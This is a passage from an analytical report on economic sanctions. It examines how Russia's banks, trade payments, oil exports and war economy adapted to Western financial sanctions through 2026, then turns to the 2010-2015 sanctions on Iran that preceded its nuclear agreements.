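Matvos and Neiman found that unsanctioned banks in the four heavily sanctioned countries also lost connections in dollars, euros and pounds, probably because of de-risking, although they might have been expected to take over their sanctioned rivals' business. They turned to the yuan instead. In 2021 the dollar or euro offered the shortest route from Belarusian banks to more than 80 percent of foreign banks, and the yuan almost never did. By 2025 the dollar and euro together offered the shortest route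 to less than half, and the yuan to about 20 percent, more than the dollar alone. Outside the heavily sanctioned countries, the yuan's share of shortest routes rose by only about one percentage point.

Drott and colleagues found much less harm to unsanctioned Russian banks. Those banks' euro payments mostly moved in line with those of banks in nearby countries such as Kazakhstan and Georgia, though they fell by half or slightly more relative to those of Chinese banks. The two studies measure different things, since a bank can lose several correspondents and still send the same amount through the rest. Timing probably matters too, because the TARGET2 records end in March 2023, nine months before the United States began to threaten the foreign banks that Russia still relied on.

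### The threat to foreign banks

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order allowing the Treasury to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled significant transactions for Russia's military-industrial base. The order applied whether a bank acted "knowingly or unknowingly", according to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024). A bank in Istanbul that handles a payment for ball bearings could therefore be at risk, because it cannot be sure who will use them.

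Suppose this bank earns $20 million a year from Russian payments, and losing its dollar accounts would cost it $5 billion. If it sees more than a 0.4 percent chance of being punished in a given year, it should give up the Russian business. The United States can therefore deter many banks while punishing very few.

Turkish banks reacted within weeks. Seven sources told Reuters that by February 2024 the order had complicated Turkish payments for Russian crude oil and Russian payments for Turkish goods (*Turkish-Russian trade hit by fresh US sanctions threat*, Cyprus Mail, 2024). In January 2024, Turkish exports to Russia of electronics and electrical equipment were 49 percent lower than a year earlier, chemicals were down 41 percent, and fresh fruit and vegetables were down 20 percent, according to *Indications grow Turkey-Russia trade hit by tightened US sanctions* (bne IntelliNews). One month's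 figures can have many causes, but the drop in fruit and vegetables suggests that banks were also turning away payments for goods with no military use.

BOFIT's *Weekly Review 20/2024* (2024) cites media reports that by spring 2024 the three largest Chinese state banks involved were refusing payments from sanctioned Russian firms, and many Chinese banks had stopped accepting even yuan from Russia. A Chinese bank doesn't need an American account to receive yuan from Russia, but it has American accounts it could lose, so the threat also affected payments that didn't involve dollars. In June the Bank of China's Russian subsidiary suspended dealings with Russian banks that were under American sanctions, according to The Moscow Times' *Bank of China Halts Payments With Sanctioned Russian Lenders* (2024).

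In *Russia's weak spot*, a September 2024 commentary from the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński found that Chinese exports to Russia fell by more than 10 percent year on year in March and April. They then returned to the previous year's level and were 10 percent above it by August. Turkey's exports to Russia did not recover as quickly and were down about 20 percent over the first seven months of the year. Small and medium-sized Russian firms had the most trouble, because large ones could afford the lawyers and accountants needed to find new routes.

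### The substitutes and their limits

Some payments for China's trade with Russia moved to small banks near the border, which do so little business abroad that an American penalty would hardly hurt them. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute in London calls this a "burner bank strategy" in Radio Free Europe's *China In Eurasia Briefing*. But Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński report that these small banks lack the resources and organisation to handle payments on the necessary scale.

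Russian firms also changed the currencies they used for trade. *Exorbitant Privilege and Economic Sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2025) reports, from records of individual transactions, that the yuan's share of Russian import invoices rose by 33 percentage points over 2022 and 2023. It names the perceived threat of secondary sanctions as one cause. According to the analysis site Re: Russia, by 2025 the ruble accounted for about 55 percent of Russia's trade payments, the yuan and other currencies of countries that had not imposed sanctions for 30 percent, and the dollar, euro and other Western currencies for 15 percent or less.

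In 2023 Russian exporters built up about $40 billion worth of rupees in Indian banks from oil sales and had trouble spending them. They eventually settled most of these transactions, partly by investing in India and partly by using other countries' currencies.

Much of the ruble's large share comes from offsetting trades rather than foreign demand for rubles. A Russian exporter leaves its earnings abroad to pay for another Russian firm's imports, and the importer pays the exporter in rubles at home, so neither needs to send money across the border. The head of Russia's financial monitoring agency told Putin that such payments take a few days and cost about as much as ordinary SWIFT transfers. He had an interest in making the system sound good, but Re: Russia also considers it fast and cheap. However, it requires someone to match importers with exporters, and it leaves both dependent on banks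 and middlemen abroad.

Russia's own messaging system, SPFS, has attracted few foreign users. It connected 557 organisations in January 2024 and 584 in April 2025, compared with more than 11,000 on SWIFT. More members would not give a Russian bank an account abroad. About 30 Russian banks had joined CIPS, China's system for cross-border yuan payments, by mid-2023. They can use it only through Chinese banks that are direct members, and those banks have reason to fear American penalties.

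Stablecoins are digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep their value fixed against an ordinary currency. They can move between users without a correspondent bank, although somebody still has to exchange them for money at each end. A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the ruble, is issued in Kyrgyzstan and backed by deposits at Promsvyazbank, one of the first seven banks the EU cut off from SWIFT. Ilan Shor, the fugitive Moldovan businessman behind it, told Putin that his business had moved $89 billion in cryptocurrencies in ten months of 2025, including $68 billion in A7A5.

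That would be a large sum compared with Russia's foreign trade of more than $700 billion a year, but the figure is Shor's own and may count the same money more than once. The research firm Chainalysis estimated the wider Russian market for crypto transfers at $376 billion in the year to June 2025. That estimate includes Russians moving their savings out of the ruble, and neither figure measures how much trade is paid for in stablecoins.

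### How much harder trade became

The EU was still adding Russian banks to its sanctions list in late 2026. On 16 November it listed 12 people and 101 organisations, including nearly 50 banks and financial institutions (Xinhua, *EU adds 113 individuals, entities to Russia sanctions list*, 2026). According to Vedomosti's *EU puts more than 40 Russian banks on its sanctions list* (2026), the additions included 49 banks, an insurer and the payment company YooMoney. The listing freezes their assets in the EU and bars European businesses from providing them with money.

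In Kommersant's *EU imposes sanctions on Russian refineries and about 50 banks* (2026), Artem Kasumyan, a Moscow lawyer, noted that the round hit relatively small companies. Small banks are worth listing if payments have moved to them from larger ones. But the EU could still find 49 to add more than four years into the war, which shows how many Russian banks it had left off the list.

The difficulties have lasted. In June 2026 Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chairman, said that payment routes were becoming "many times more complex" and that intermediary banks often rejected payments without a detailed explanation (Ma, 2026, *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?*). His account is fairly good evidence, because a Russian state banker has little reason to exaggerate the success of American sanctions.

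The cost of these payment problems is harder to measure. A Bank of Finland study found that China's export prices for machinery and other goods with possible military uses rose by 87 percent for Russia between 2021 and 2024, against 9 percent for similar goods sold elsewhere, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. Payment problems can explain only part of that gap, because export controls had also removed many of the Chinese firms' competitors, allowing the remaining sellers to charge more.

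Russia imported $187 billion of goods in the first eight months of 2024, or about $280 billion at an annual rate. Each percentage point that sanctions add to the cost of paying for imports comes to roughly $2.8 billion a year. Five points would come to about $14 billion a year, slightly more than a year's interest at 4 percent on the frozen reserves. That is a substantial cost, but a government that cares enough about winning a war can pay it for years.

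Trade volume held up well. Imports in those eight months were about 8 percent lower than a year earlier, and exports were a little over 1 percent lower. Some of the fall in imports may have had other causes, such as the Russian central bank's interest rate, which had reached 19 percent by September. Sanctions on banks stopped many payments and drove some firms out of foreign trade, but most trade continued through other routes.

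The governments imposing sanctions never tried to block every payment route, however. In 2022 the EU left Gazprombank, which handled gas payments, connected to SWIFT. When the US government threatened foreign banks in December 2023, it still wanted Russian oil to reach the market, because a jump in gasoline prices would have hurt President Biden in the coming election. Russia's experience is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a large economy whose energy payments were cut off as well.

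## Russia: oil income, industry and the war under sanctions

In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5 percent in 2022 and 2.3 percent in 2023. It shrank by 1.2 percent in 2022, according to IMF figures in *Down But Not Out*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), then grew by 4.1 percent in 2023 and 4.9 percent in 2024. Russia's output in 2023 was about 15 percent higher than the IMF's forecasts implied.

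The forecasters probably underestimated how well a country with its own energy, food and arms industry could cope, though their error doesn't mean that sanctions did Russia no harm. Russia also had time to prepare. After the sanctions of 2014, it banned almost all Western food and subsidised its own farms. Over 15 years, the share of imported food in its shops fell by half, to 18 percent.

### A boom built on war spending

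CSIS attributes the growth mainly to government spending that stayed in the country. When a Russian government spent this heavily in the past, much of the money went abroad as people bought imports and foreign assets. In 2022 Russia's capital controls stopped part of that outflow, and Western governments stopped much of the rest by restricting Russian investments and bank deposits in Europe. Foreign companies that sold their Russian businesses had to leave the proceeds in special accounts inside Russia. The financial sanctions therefore helped the Kremlin in one respect, by keeping in Russia money that wealthy Russians would have liked to move out.

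The government also suspended a budget rule under which it had saved the income earned when oil prices exceeded a set level. Federal spending grew by an average of 17.9 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Milov (2026) in *Russian economy on the brink of recession*. Arms factories competed with the army and other employers for workers, and in 2024 wages rose 8.7 percent after inflation.

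In 2025 the government held spending growth to 6.8 percent, and economic growth fell to 1.0 percent. Spending jumped again in the first five months of 2026, by 17 percent, but this time the economy barely responded, shrinking by 0.2 percent in the first quarter and growing by 1.3 percent in the second.

### The economy in late 2026

BOFIT (2026) expects Russia's economy to grow about 1 percent in 2026 and half a percent in each of the next two years. The IMF expects 0.9 percent in both 2026 and 2027, according to Meduza's *IMF lowers forecast for Russia’s economic growth* (2026). Russia's economy ministry forecasts only 0.6 percent for 2026 but expects growth to speed up afterwards.

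BOFIT's explanation is that Russia has reached the limits of its labour force and factories, so more spending adds to inflation. Consumer prices rose 6 percent in the year to August. In September the central bank kept its policy rate at 14 percent, which makes borrowing to build a factory very expensive, and fixed investment was 10 percent lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Households have been less affected so far, because real wages were still rising by about 4 percent a year in the spring.

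BOFIT puts Russia's budget deficit at nearly 4 percent of GDP in 2025 and, on official estimates, about 3 percent in 2026. The KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics puts the 2025 deficit at only 2.6 percent (Aris 2026, *Russia's economy rebounds 1.3% in the second quarter but budget strains deepen*), but that covers only the federal budget, and regional governments also ran record deficits. The liquid part of the National Wealth Fund, where Russia keeps its oil savings, held about 4 trillion rubles (€42 billion, or 1.7 percent of GDP) at the end of August, enough to cover roughly seven months of this year's deficit.

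Financial sanctions make the deficit harder to cover because they have driven away foreign lenders. The Russian government's foreign debt fell by 70 percent between the end of 2021 and the end of 2024 (Simola, 2026, *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*). Lenders in countries outside the sanctions coalition have not replaced the Western ones. The government now depends on Russian banks, which have become reluctant to lend. On 1 July 2026 the finance ministry offered 110 billion rubles of bonds, sold 9.1 billion, and then suspended its weekly auctions.

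Russia does not yet face a funding crisis. Government debt is only about 15 percent of GDP, and BOFIT expects Russia to keep covering its deficits, with the central bank as a last resort. A government that borrows in its own currency can always have its central bank create more, but this raises inflation, which is likely to constrain the war budget before any shortage of rubles does.

### How the oil price cap was meant to work

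Before the invasion, the EU was Russia's main oil customer. It banned imports of most Russian crude in December 2022 and of refined products in February 2023. It also planned to stop European companies from insuring or carrying Russian oil bound for other countries. Many of the tankers Russia used depended on those companies, so a ban on these services could have taken a lot of oil off the world market. The US government in particular feared a jump in gasoline prices.

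The G7 and the EU settled on a price cap instead. Western companies could insure, finance and ship Russian crude to other countries, but only if the buyer paid $60 a barrel or less.

Suppose the market price of oil is $80 a barrel and a barrel costs Russia $20 to produce and deliver. If Russia sells the barrel to an Indian refinery for $60, using European insurance, it makes $40. If it refuses and can't find another ship, it makes nothing. Russia therefore has an incentive to keep exporting, which would maintain the world's supply, and the Indian refinery gains the $20 that Russia loses.

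The scheme worked only as long as Russia needed Western ships and insurers, and Russia soon greatly reduced that need by assembling a shadow fleet of ageing tankers with obscured ownership and insurance. Simola reports that most of Russia's crude exports now travel on such ships or on vessels already under sanctions. The United States began to sanction individual tankers, and buyers in India and China avoided those for fear of secondary sanctions. CSIS notes that these measures took effect only in 2024, too late to do much damage to Russia's finances while it was putting its economy on a war footing.

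In September 2025 the EU replaced its fixed price cap on Russian crude with one that moves with the market, now $44.70 a barrel. BOFIT expects Russian crude to average $72 in 2026. At that price, most of it must be travelling without lawful European services or with false papers.

Russia redirected its oil to Asia, and India and China now take almost 60 percent of its exports of crude and refined products. Export volumes held fairly steady until recently, but Russia had to accept lower prices. Simola cites research that attributes the discount to longer voyages and the bargaining power of the remaining buyers. Both result largely from Europe's refusal to buy Russian oil, which is a trade measure, so financial sanctions alone don't explain the discount.

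In October 2025 the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's largest oil companies. The price cap did not penalize a refinery in Gujarat that bought Rosneft's oil at the market price and used no Western services, but after October such a refinery risked losing its own access to dollars. According to Simola, preliminary evidence suggests these sanctions reduced the volume of Russia's oil exports as well as the price. KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026) says they contributed to major disruptions in the Russian oil industry during a global oil surplus. It also calls for sanctions on the companies that have since replaced Rosneft and Lukoil.

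Russia's seaborne crude exports recovered and reached a record by early June 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Milov cites. By then the war with Iran had made buyers desperate for oil and Washington had temporarily waived some of its sanctions, so it is impossible to say how long the drop in exports would have lasted in a calmer market.

### What a $20 discount costs

BOFIT finds that Russian crude sold for about $20 a barrel less than comparable grades over the 12 months before its October forecast. From 2023 to 2025, the average discount to North Sea crude was $14, according to International Energy Agency figures in Simola's paper. The sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, which began at about the start of BOFIT's 12 months, may explain part of the increase. But the two figures may not use the same benchmark, and the war with Iran also affected shipping costs.

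If Russia receives $72 for a barrel that would otherwise fetch $92, it loses 22 percent of the barrel's value. For every million barrels it exports per day, the loss is

$20 × 1 million × 365 = $7.3 billion a year

Russia earned $15.8 billion from oil exports in June 2026. If it lost $20 for every $72 it received, the discount cost it about $4.4 billion that month. This is a rough estimate, because the earnings include refined fuels, which have their own prices and discounts.

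Oil and gas provide roughly 20 percent of federal income. If all of that revenue rose in proportion to the oil price, ending the discount would increase federal income by 5 or 6 percent, which would help the budget but not transform it.

CSIS suspects that the reported discounts exaggerated the damage. Russia used to tax oil on the export price that companies reported, which they could easily distort. The government has since tied the tax to the world price and the amount produced, so the discount should now hurt oil companies' profits more than the budget. Simola, however, describes a fairly direct link between a lower export price and lower tax revenue. Either way, the discount reduces the country's total income from oil.

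A high world price can outweigh the discount. Russia's budget for 2026 assumed a price of $59 a barrel, so at $72 Russia earns $13 a barrel more than it planned, even after the discount. Little of this extra income has reached the treasury. Oil and gas receipts were 16.8 percent lower in the first seven months of 2026 than a year earlier. One reason is that when world prices rise, the government pays oil companies to keep fuel cheap at home. Those subsidies came to 622 billion rubles between April and June.

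### Components and weapons

Export controls forbid companies to sell certain goods to Russia, whichever bank handles the payment, so they depend on control over the supply of goods rather than over finance. A state that dominated finance but not the manufacture of chips or machine tools could not impose effective export controls on its own. Russia has faced both export controls and financial sanctions since 2022, and the controls probably caused most of the damage to its supply of components.

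Countries that joined the sanctions now sell much less to Russia, while many others sell more, especially sanctioned goods. Some of these sales are legal, such as when a Chinese factory sells its own circuit boards. In other cases, a trader in Central Asia, the Caucasus, Turkey or the Middle East buys Western goods and sends them on to Russia. Studies of Russia's arms industry find that it still obtains Western components this way.

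The recovery is incomplete. Simola compares trade in processors, transistors, bearings, aerials and printed circuits in 2021 and 2024, and finds that the value of Russia's purchases fell. The quantity fell further because prices rose. Prices of sanctioned goods from China rose by 40 to 60 percent more than those of other products, and prices of sanctioned goods from Central Asia doubled. If Russia spends 20 percent less on a component whose price has risen by half, it gets only 53 percent as many. Russian companies also report in surveys that the substitutes are often of lower quality.

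Companies that relied on imported parts lost revenue and profit, most of all in science and technology. The arms industry avoided much of this damage. Moscow publishes little about weapons production, but the indirect evidence is consistent. CSIS found defence production rising while the rest of the economy nearly stagnated. BOFIT wrote in October 2026 that Russia could still maintain the production its war requires. A Russian think tank that advises the government estimated that civilian industry shrank by about 3 percent in April 2026, according to Milov. When parts and workers are scarce, the state can send them to the arms factories first. Export controls made weapons more expensive and left less for civilian industry, but arms production still grew.

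### Sanctions and drone strikes

By August 2026 Russia's oil export volume was about 10 percent lower than a year earlier. BOFIT attributes much of the fall to Ukrainian drone and missile strikes on refineries and oil terminals, and to the export restrictions Russia then imposed to protect its own supply. At the worst point, about 40 percent of Russia's refining capacity was out of action or constrained. Russia, one of the world's largest fuel exporters, had to import gasoline from India, Morocco and Kazakhstan.

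A simple example compares the two kinds of pressure, assuming 100 barrels, a market price of $92 a barrel, a discount of $20 a barrel and a 10 percent loss of volume.

| | Barrels sold | Price | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount, no damage | 100 | $92 | $9,200 |
| Discount only | 100 | $72 | $7,200 |
| Damage only | 90 | $92 | $8,280 |
| Both | 90 | $72 | $6,480 |

By this estimate, the discount costs Russia more than twice as much as the lost volume, even if the strikes caused all of that loss. But the example omits much of the strikes' effect. They damaged refineries, so Russia had to export crude instead of more valuable fuels, and its oil earnings fell by $5 billion between May and June. Russia also had to pay for repairs, and fuel shortages raised prices across the economy. Middlemen in Dubai can help Russia evade the price cap, but they can't replace its lost refining capacity.

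Milov argues that the sanctions have done far more economic damage than the drones, but some of his evidence is out of date. He wrote in June, when he still considered talk of widespread fuel shortages exaggerated. He also blames the collapse of investment on Russia's loss of access to Western capital markets. But Russia lost that access in 2022 and investment began to fall only in 2025, and Milov himself says that companies pay for more than 60 percent of their investment out of profits. Falling profits and high interest rates fit the timing better. Sanctions contributed to both by raising costs, but so did government spending.

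### The relief of 2026

Western governments loosened several sanctions on Russian energy in 2026, mostly to get more fuel onto the market. In March, after Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the US Treasury issued a 30-day licence for the sale of Russian oil already at sea. It renewed the licence in April and May, then let it lapse on 17 June. President Trump explained that "we're not looking to impede the oil" and that oil was flowing through the strait again (The Moscow Times, *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time*, 2026).

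On 20 May Britain banned fuel that refineries in third countries make from Russian crude, but temporarily licensed imports of diesel and jet fuel. According to Naharnet's *Britain eases new sanctions on Russian oil as fuel prices surge* (2026), the government wanted to protect consumers from rising living costs. The licence will end by 1 January 2027, under the timetable in the Department for Business and Trade's *UK to set end date for imports of Russian diesel* (2026).

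The largest concession came from Washington in October. Ukrainian strikes had led Russia to ban diesel exports in July, and American diesel had reached a record $6.53 a gallon. After a call with Putin on 9 October, Trump announced that Russia would release up to 4.8 million tonnes of diesel. The US Treasury lifted sanctions on Russian diesel until 7 April 2027, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Lifts Sanctions on Russian Diesel for Six Months After Trump-Putin Call*. PBS News' *Trump strikes deal with Putin for Russian diesel in sharp reversal* (2026) connects the deal to high fuel prices before the midterm elections.

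The deal could do little about those prices. Even if all the promised diesel arrived at once, it would cover the world's shortfall for only about three weeks, according to *U.S. sanctions relief on Russian diesel unlikely to cool fuel prices* (Xie, 2026). More than half of the promised diesel also depended on the condition of Russia's refineries.

High oil prices do not explain every exemption. Greece held up the EU's sanctions package in July until it won permission for its shipping firms to keep carrying Russian liquefied gas from the Arctic, according to diplomats cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *EU locks in oil price cap in new Russia sanctions*. In October the United States extended a waiver for Lukoil into 2027 (Euronews' *US extends sanctions waiver for Russian oil giant Lukoil* (2026)). The waiver lets Lukoil's filling stations outside Russia stay open, according to the Ukrainian site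 BlackSeaNews, so it seems intended more to protect foreign customers than to lower the price of crude.

Other measures became stricter. The same EU package froze the price cap at $44.70 for a year, when the usual formula would have raised it. The Commission wanted to stop Russia from profiting from the higher world price (Verhelst, *EU proposes freezing Russian oil price cap*, 2026). EU officials expect the freeze to cost Russia €3.5 billion over the year (Primorske novice, *Rusija zaradi nespremenjene cenovne kapice za nafto ob več milijard evrov*, 2026), about what it earned from oil exports in a single week of June. On 8 October, a day before the diesel deal, Britain announced 38 new listings, including oil companies and shadow-fleet tankers (FCDO, *New UK sanctions hit the money, oil and supply chains*, 2026).

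In return for the American relief, Russia promised to sell diesel, which it was glad to do, and it did not have to stop fighting. Each time a sender lifts sanctions for its own reasons, the target has more reason to expect the sender to do so again. In the bargaining condition, this raises q, the chance of relief without a concession, and so reduces what Russia would gain by conceding.

### The case for slow success and the case for failure

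The KSE Institute makes the stronger case for giving sanctions time. It argues that Russia's position changed fundamentally in 2025, when the war boom ended, oil revenue fell and the deficit grew. It says sanctions played a key role in this, along with low world oil prices. By mid-2026 it thought the windfall from the Iran war had lifted Russia only from decline to stagnation, and that the underlying weaknesses were "too deep to be offset". The institute is Ukrainian and wants tougher sanctions, but BOFIT, which has less at stake, also says Russia faces increasingly painful choices.

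The argument is that sanctions reduce a country's ability to absorb shocks, so each new shock does more harm. Russia absorbed the first ones with its oil savings and idle workers, and has now used up much of both. BOFIT expects the price of Russian crude to fall to $57 in 2028, below the price assumed in the 2026 budget. If the discount persists, that will test the argument much better than 2026 did. Simola adds that the countries imposing sanctions could still do more, since 40 percent of the EU's pre-war trade with Russia remains outside the sanctions, though the amounts are now fairly small.

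Simola describes the main aim of the sanctions as weakening Russia's ability to finance and sustain its war, and they have had some success at this. But she also writes that their costs to Russia have not been large enough to halt the war, and that Ukraine still needs weapons and money.

The sanctions have so far failed to coerce Russia. More than four and a half years after the invasion, it has not conceded any significant part of what the senders demand. War spending has risen to about a fifth of all government spending, and BOFIT expects it to keep growing quickly. BOFIT writes that the government appears "willing to accept the pain". It also sees no sign of imminent collapse, so the senders cannot easily claim that the economy will soon force a decision.

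Supporters of sanctions can fairly reply that nobody has tried full sanctions on Russia. The sanctioning governments spared most of its oil trade in 2022, waited until 2024 to seriously target the tankers and sanctioned the two biggest oil companies only in late 2025. A complete cut-off in the first months, when savers were already fleeing the ruble, might have had a different result. But the governments held back because they worried about what their own voters would pay for fuel, and in 2026 the same worry made them pull back. If Russia eventually makes concessions, it will be hard to know how much the sanctions contributed, because Ukraine's army and drones have also been weakening the Russian government and oil industry.

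## Iran, 2010 to 2015: sanctions that ended in a nuclear agreement

Iran made concessions under sanctions, which Russia has not done. In November 2013, after almost two years of sanctions on its oil sales and central bank, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in July 2015 it agreed to much tighter ones. This is the strongest modern case for financial coercion, but it is disputed because the United States and its partners also gave up their main demand, that Iran stop enriching uranium.

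Enriching uranium raises its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically need 3 to 5 percent, and bombs about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both, so a country that enriches uranium for power stations also moves closer to a bomb. Iran insisted that it had a right to enrich, while the UN Security Council demanded that it suspend all enrichment.

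### How the sanctions built up

The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in December 2006 and its fourth round in June 2010. They covered nuclear and missile supplies, arms, and the assets of named companies and people, but they did not stop other countries from buying Iranian oil. The United States and the EU added much harsher measures of their own.

In July 2010 President Obama signed a law under which foreign banks that knowingly did significant business with blacklisted Iranian banks could lose their correspondent accounts in the United States. By May 2013 the Treasury had used this power against only two foreign banks, one in China and one in Iraq, according to the *Written Testimony* (2013) to Congress of David Cohen, who ran the Treasury's sanctions work. Cohen said that the threat alone had driven the overwhelming majority of other foreign banks away from the blacklisted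 Iranian banks.

On 31 December 2011 Obama signed another law, extending the threat to foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, which collected most of the country's oil money. A sudden halt to Iran's exports might have raised the oil price so much that Iran earned as much from fewer barrels. The law therefore let a country's banks keep paying for Iranian oil if the country significantly reduced its purchases, with a review every 180 days. *Iran Sanctions* (Katzman, 2014) explains that officials largely adopted 18 percent as the standard for a significant reduction. The oil provisions applied only while the president certified that the world had enough oil from other suppliers.

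The EU, which bought almost a quarter of Iran's oil, announced an embargo in January 2012 and brought it fully into force on 1 July. It also barred European insurers from covering tankers that carried Iranian oil to other buyers. Those insurers covered about 95 percent of the world's tankers, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA). South Korea and Japan announced they would buy no Iranian oil in July. Japan's parliament then approved up to $7.6 billion in state guarantees to replace the missing insurance (Oil & Gas Journal's *Iran's oil exports*).

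Iran's removal from SWIFT came between these steps. Swift (2012) announced on 15 March that an EU decision required it to stop serving Iranian banks under European sanctions. It planned to disconnect about 30 banks two days later, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). It is hard to say how much this added to the pressure on Iran, because the EU had already sanctioned these banks and many foreign banks were avoiding Iran for fear of American penalties.

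### Money that Iran earned but could not spend

The most inventive measure, which took effect on 6 February 2013, required any country whose banks had permission to pay for Iranian oil to keep the money within its borders.

If an Indian refinery bought $100 million of Iranian crude, it paid the money into an Iranian account at a bank in India. Iran could spend the money on Indian rice or machinery, or on food and medicine from elsewhere, but could not bring it home or use it to buy machine parts in Germany. If the Indian bank allowed such a transfer, it risked losing its own accounts in the United States. Russian exporters had a similar problem with rupees in 2023, but American law created Iran's problem deliberately, and did so in every country that still bought Iranian oil.

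By the summer of 2013, Iran was selling about $3.4 billion of oil a month, but $1.5 billion of that was piling up abroad, partly because Iran could not find enough goods to buy in the countries that owed it money. That left it $1.9 billion a month to spend. In 2011 its oil exports earned $95 billion, or $7.9 billion a month, according to the EIA's *Sanctions reduced Iran's oil exports and revenues in 2012* (2013). The figures come from different estimates, but they suggest that usable oil income fell by about three quarters, while the volume of exports fell by a little more than half.

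The same rules locked up most of Iran's reserves. Katzman put the reserves at nearly $100 billion in early 2014, $60 billion to $80 billion of which Iran could not bring home. Russia got through the loss of its reserves in 2022 because its export income was booming, but Iran lost the use of most of its reserves and more than half of its oil exports at about the same time.

### The damage to the economy

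Van de Graaf, a political scientist, recalls that sanctions experts and oil-market watchers initially doubted that the oil sanctions would even reduce Iran's exports. Katzman's figures show how wrong they were (in thousands of barrels per day, with the largest cuts first):

| Buyer | Cut | 2011 | Around the end of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | nearly all | 600 | almost none |
| Smaller buyers | nearly all | 280 | almost none |
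| South Korea | 43% | 230 | 130 |
| Turkey | 40% | 200 | 120 |
| Japan | 38% | 325 | 200 |
| India | 38% | 320 | 200 |
| China | 24% | 550 | 420 |
| All buyers | 57% | about 2,500 | about 1,070 |

The EU's embargo, a trade measure, directly accounts for 42 percent of the drop. The rest came from countries that had no embargo but responded to the threat to their banks, the loss of insurance, or both.

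The rial fell from 13,000 to the dollar in September 2011 to about 40,000 in October 2012, losing two thirds of its value. Inflation reached about 45 percent in July 2013. Output shrank by almost 6 percent in the Iranian year that began in March 2012, according to the IMF (2014), and the fund expected a further fall of 1 to 2 percent the following year. Before the nuclear sanctions, from 1997 to 2005, growth had averaged 4.7 percent a year and inflation 14.5 percent.

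Once Iran had an interim deal, the economy stabilised. The rial recovered to about 28,000, output grew by 3 percent in 2014/15, and inflation had fallen to around 10 percent by late 2015 (IMF 2015).

Iran's government caused some of this damage itself. According to the IMF, the economy worsened markedly after a subsidy reform in late 2010 and the tightening of sanctions in 2012. The reform cut subsidies on fuel and other goods and gave about 60 million people cash payments instead, which some economists think fed inflation.

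The most careful attempt to separate the causes is by Laudati and Pesaran (2021), in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage*. Iran has lived under some sanctions since 1979, so no clean period without them exists for comparison. Laudati and Pesaran instead measured how intense the sanctions were in each quarter from 1989 to 2020. They counted articles about sanctions on Iran in six American and British newspapers, scaled the counts from 0 to 1, and subtracted 0.4 times a similar count of articles about sanctions being lifted. They then estimated how economic growth responded, controlling for conditions in the world economy. In simplified form, their result is

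lost growth per quarter = 3.1% × sanctions index

The index had a median of 0.16, which gives a loss of 0.5 percent a quarter, or 2 percent a year. The paper concludes that without sanctions Iran might have grown by 4 to 5 percent a year instead of 3 percent. The index averaged 0.48 in 2012 to 2014, which by the same formula implies a loss of about 6 percent a year, though this assumes that three times the coverage means three times the damage.

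These figures are uncertain, with a margin of error on the main estimate that runs from about 0.4 to 3.6 percent a year. The index also measures newspaper coverage rather than hardship. It peaked at the end of 2011, before the oil embargo or the SWIFT exclusion had begun, and its correlation with the number of Iranian names on the US sanctions list is only 0.38. Journalists probably write more about sanctions when war looks likely too, so some of the estimated effect may come from fear of war. The method also cannot separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the bad policies they encouraged, such as keeping several exchange rates at once, which let people with access to cheap dollars resell them at a profit.

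The length of the sanctions seems to matter a great deal. In the 2021 version of the paper, sanctions lasting one quarter explained only about 5 percent of the unpredictable variation in growth. In the published version, sanctions lasting two years could explain up to 60 percent.

Laudati and Pesaran find that sanctions had little direct effect on inflation, and they trace its persistence to domestic mismanagement. They also find that some of Iran's rulers may have gained from sanctions. The Revolutionary Guards, a military force with large business interests, arguably benefited as foreign competitors left. In the bargaining condition, any such gain makes L, the loss that relief would end, smaller for the rulers than for the country.

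### What each side gave up

In the interim deal of November 2013, Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5 percent and to neutralise its stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, which it could have turned into bomb material most quickly. It also froze its stock of less enriched uranium, limited its centrifuges, halted progress on a heavy-water reactor at Arak and admitted more inspectors.

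In return, Iran received relief worth $6 billion to $7 billion over six months, according to Cohen's *Assessing the P5+1 Joint Plan of Action with Iran* (2013). Most of this was $4.2 billion of Iran's own trapped funds. The United States also stopped requiring buyers of Iranian oil to keep cutting their purchases. Cohen expected the remaining oil sanctions to cost Iran $30 billion over the same six months, so Iran was clearly counting on a larger settlement later.

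The 2015 agreement went much further on both sides:

| Iran gave up | Iran kept | Iran received |
|---|---|---|
| Most of its low-enriched uranium | Limited enrichment on its own soil | An end to UN and EU nuclear sanctions |
| The fuel in its plutonium-producing reactor | Its missile programme | An easing of some American sanctions |
| Freedom from close inspection | Its armed allies in the region | The use of its trapped reserves |

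Iran's concessions were large enough to meet Pape's requirement that the target concede a significant part of the demand. But the Security Council had demanded that Iran halt all enrichment, and Iran never agreed to do so permanently.

### Whether sanctions caused the agreement

President Obama said in December 2013 that sanctions had led Iranians to want a new direction and that this "brought President Rouhani to power" (Jadaliyya). Hassan Rouhani, a relatively moderate cleric, had won the presidency that June after campaigning to ease sanctions and end Iran's isolation. Before the election, Iranian negotiators meeting in Kazakhstan had already asked for sanctions relief in exchange for nuclear concessions. Cohen argued that they would not have done so unless sanctions had affected their thinking.

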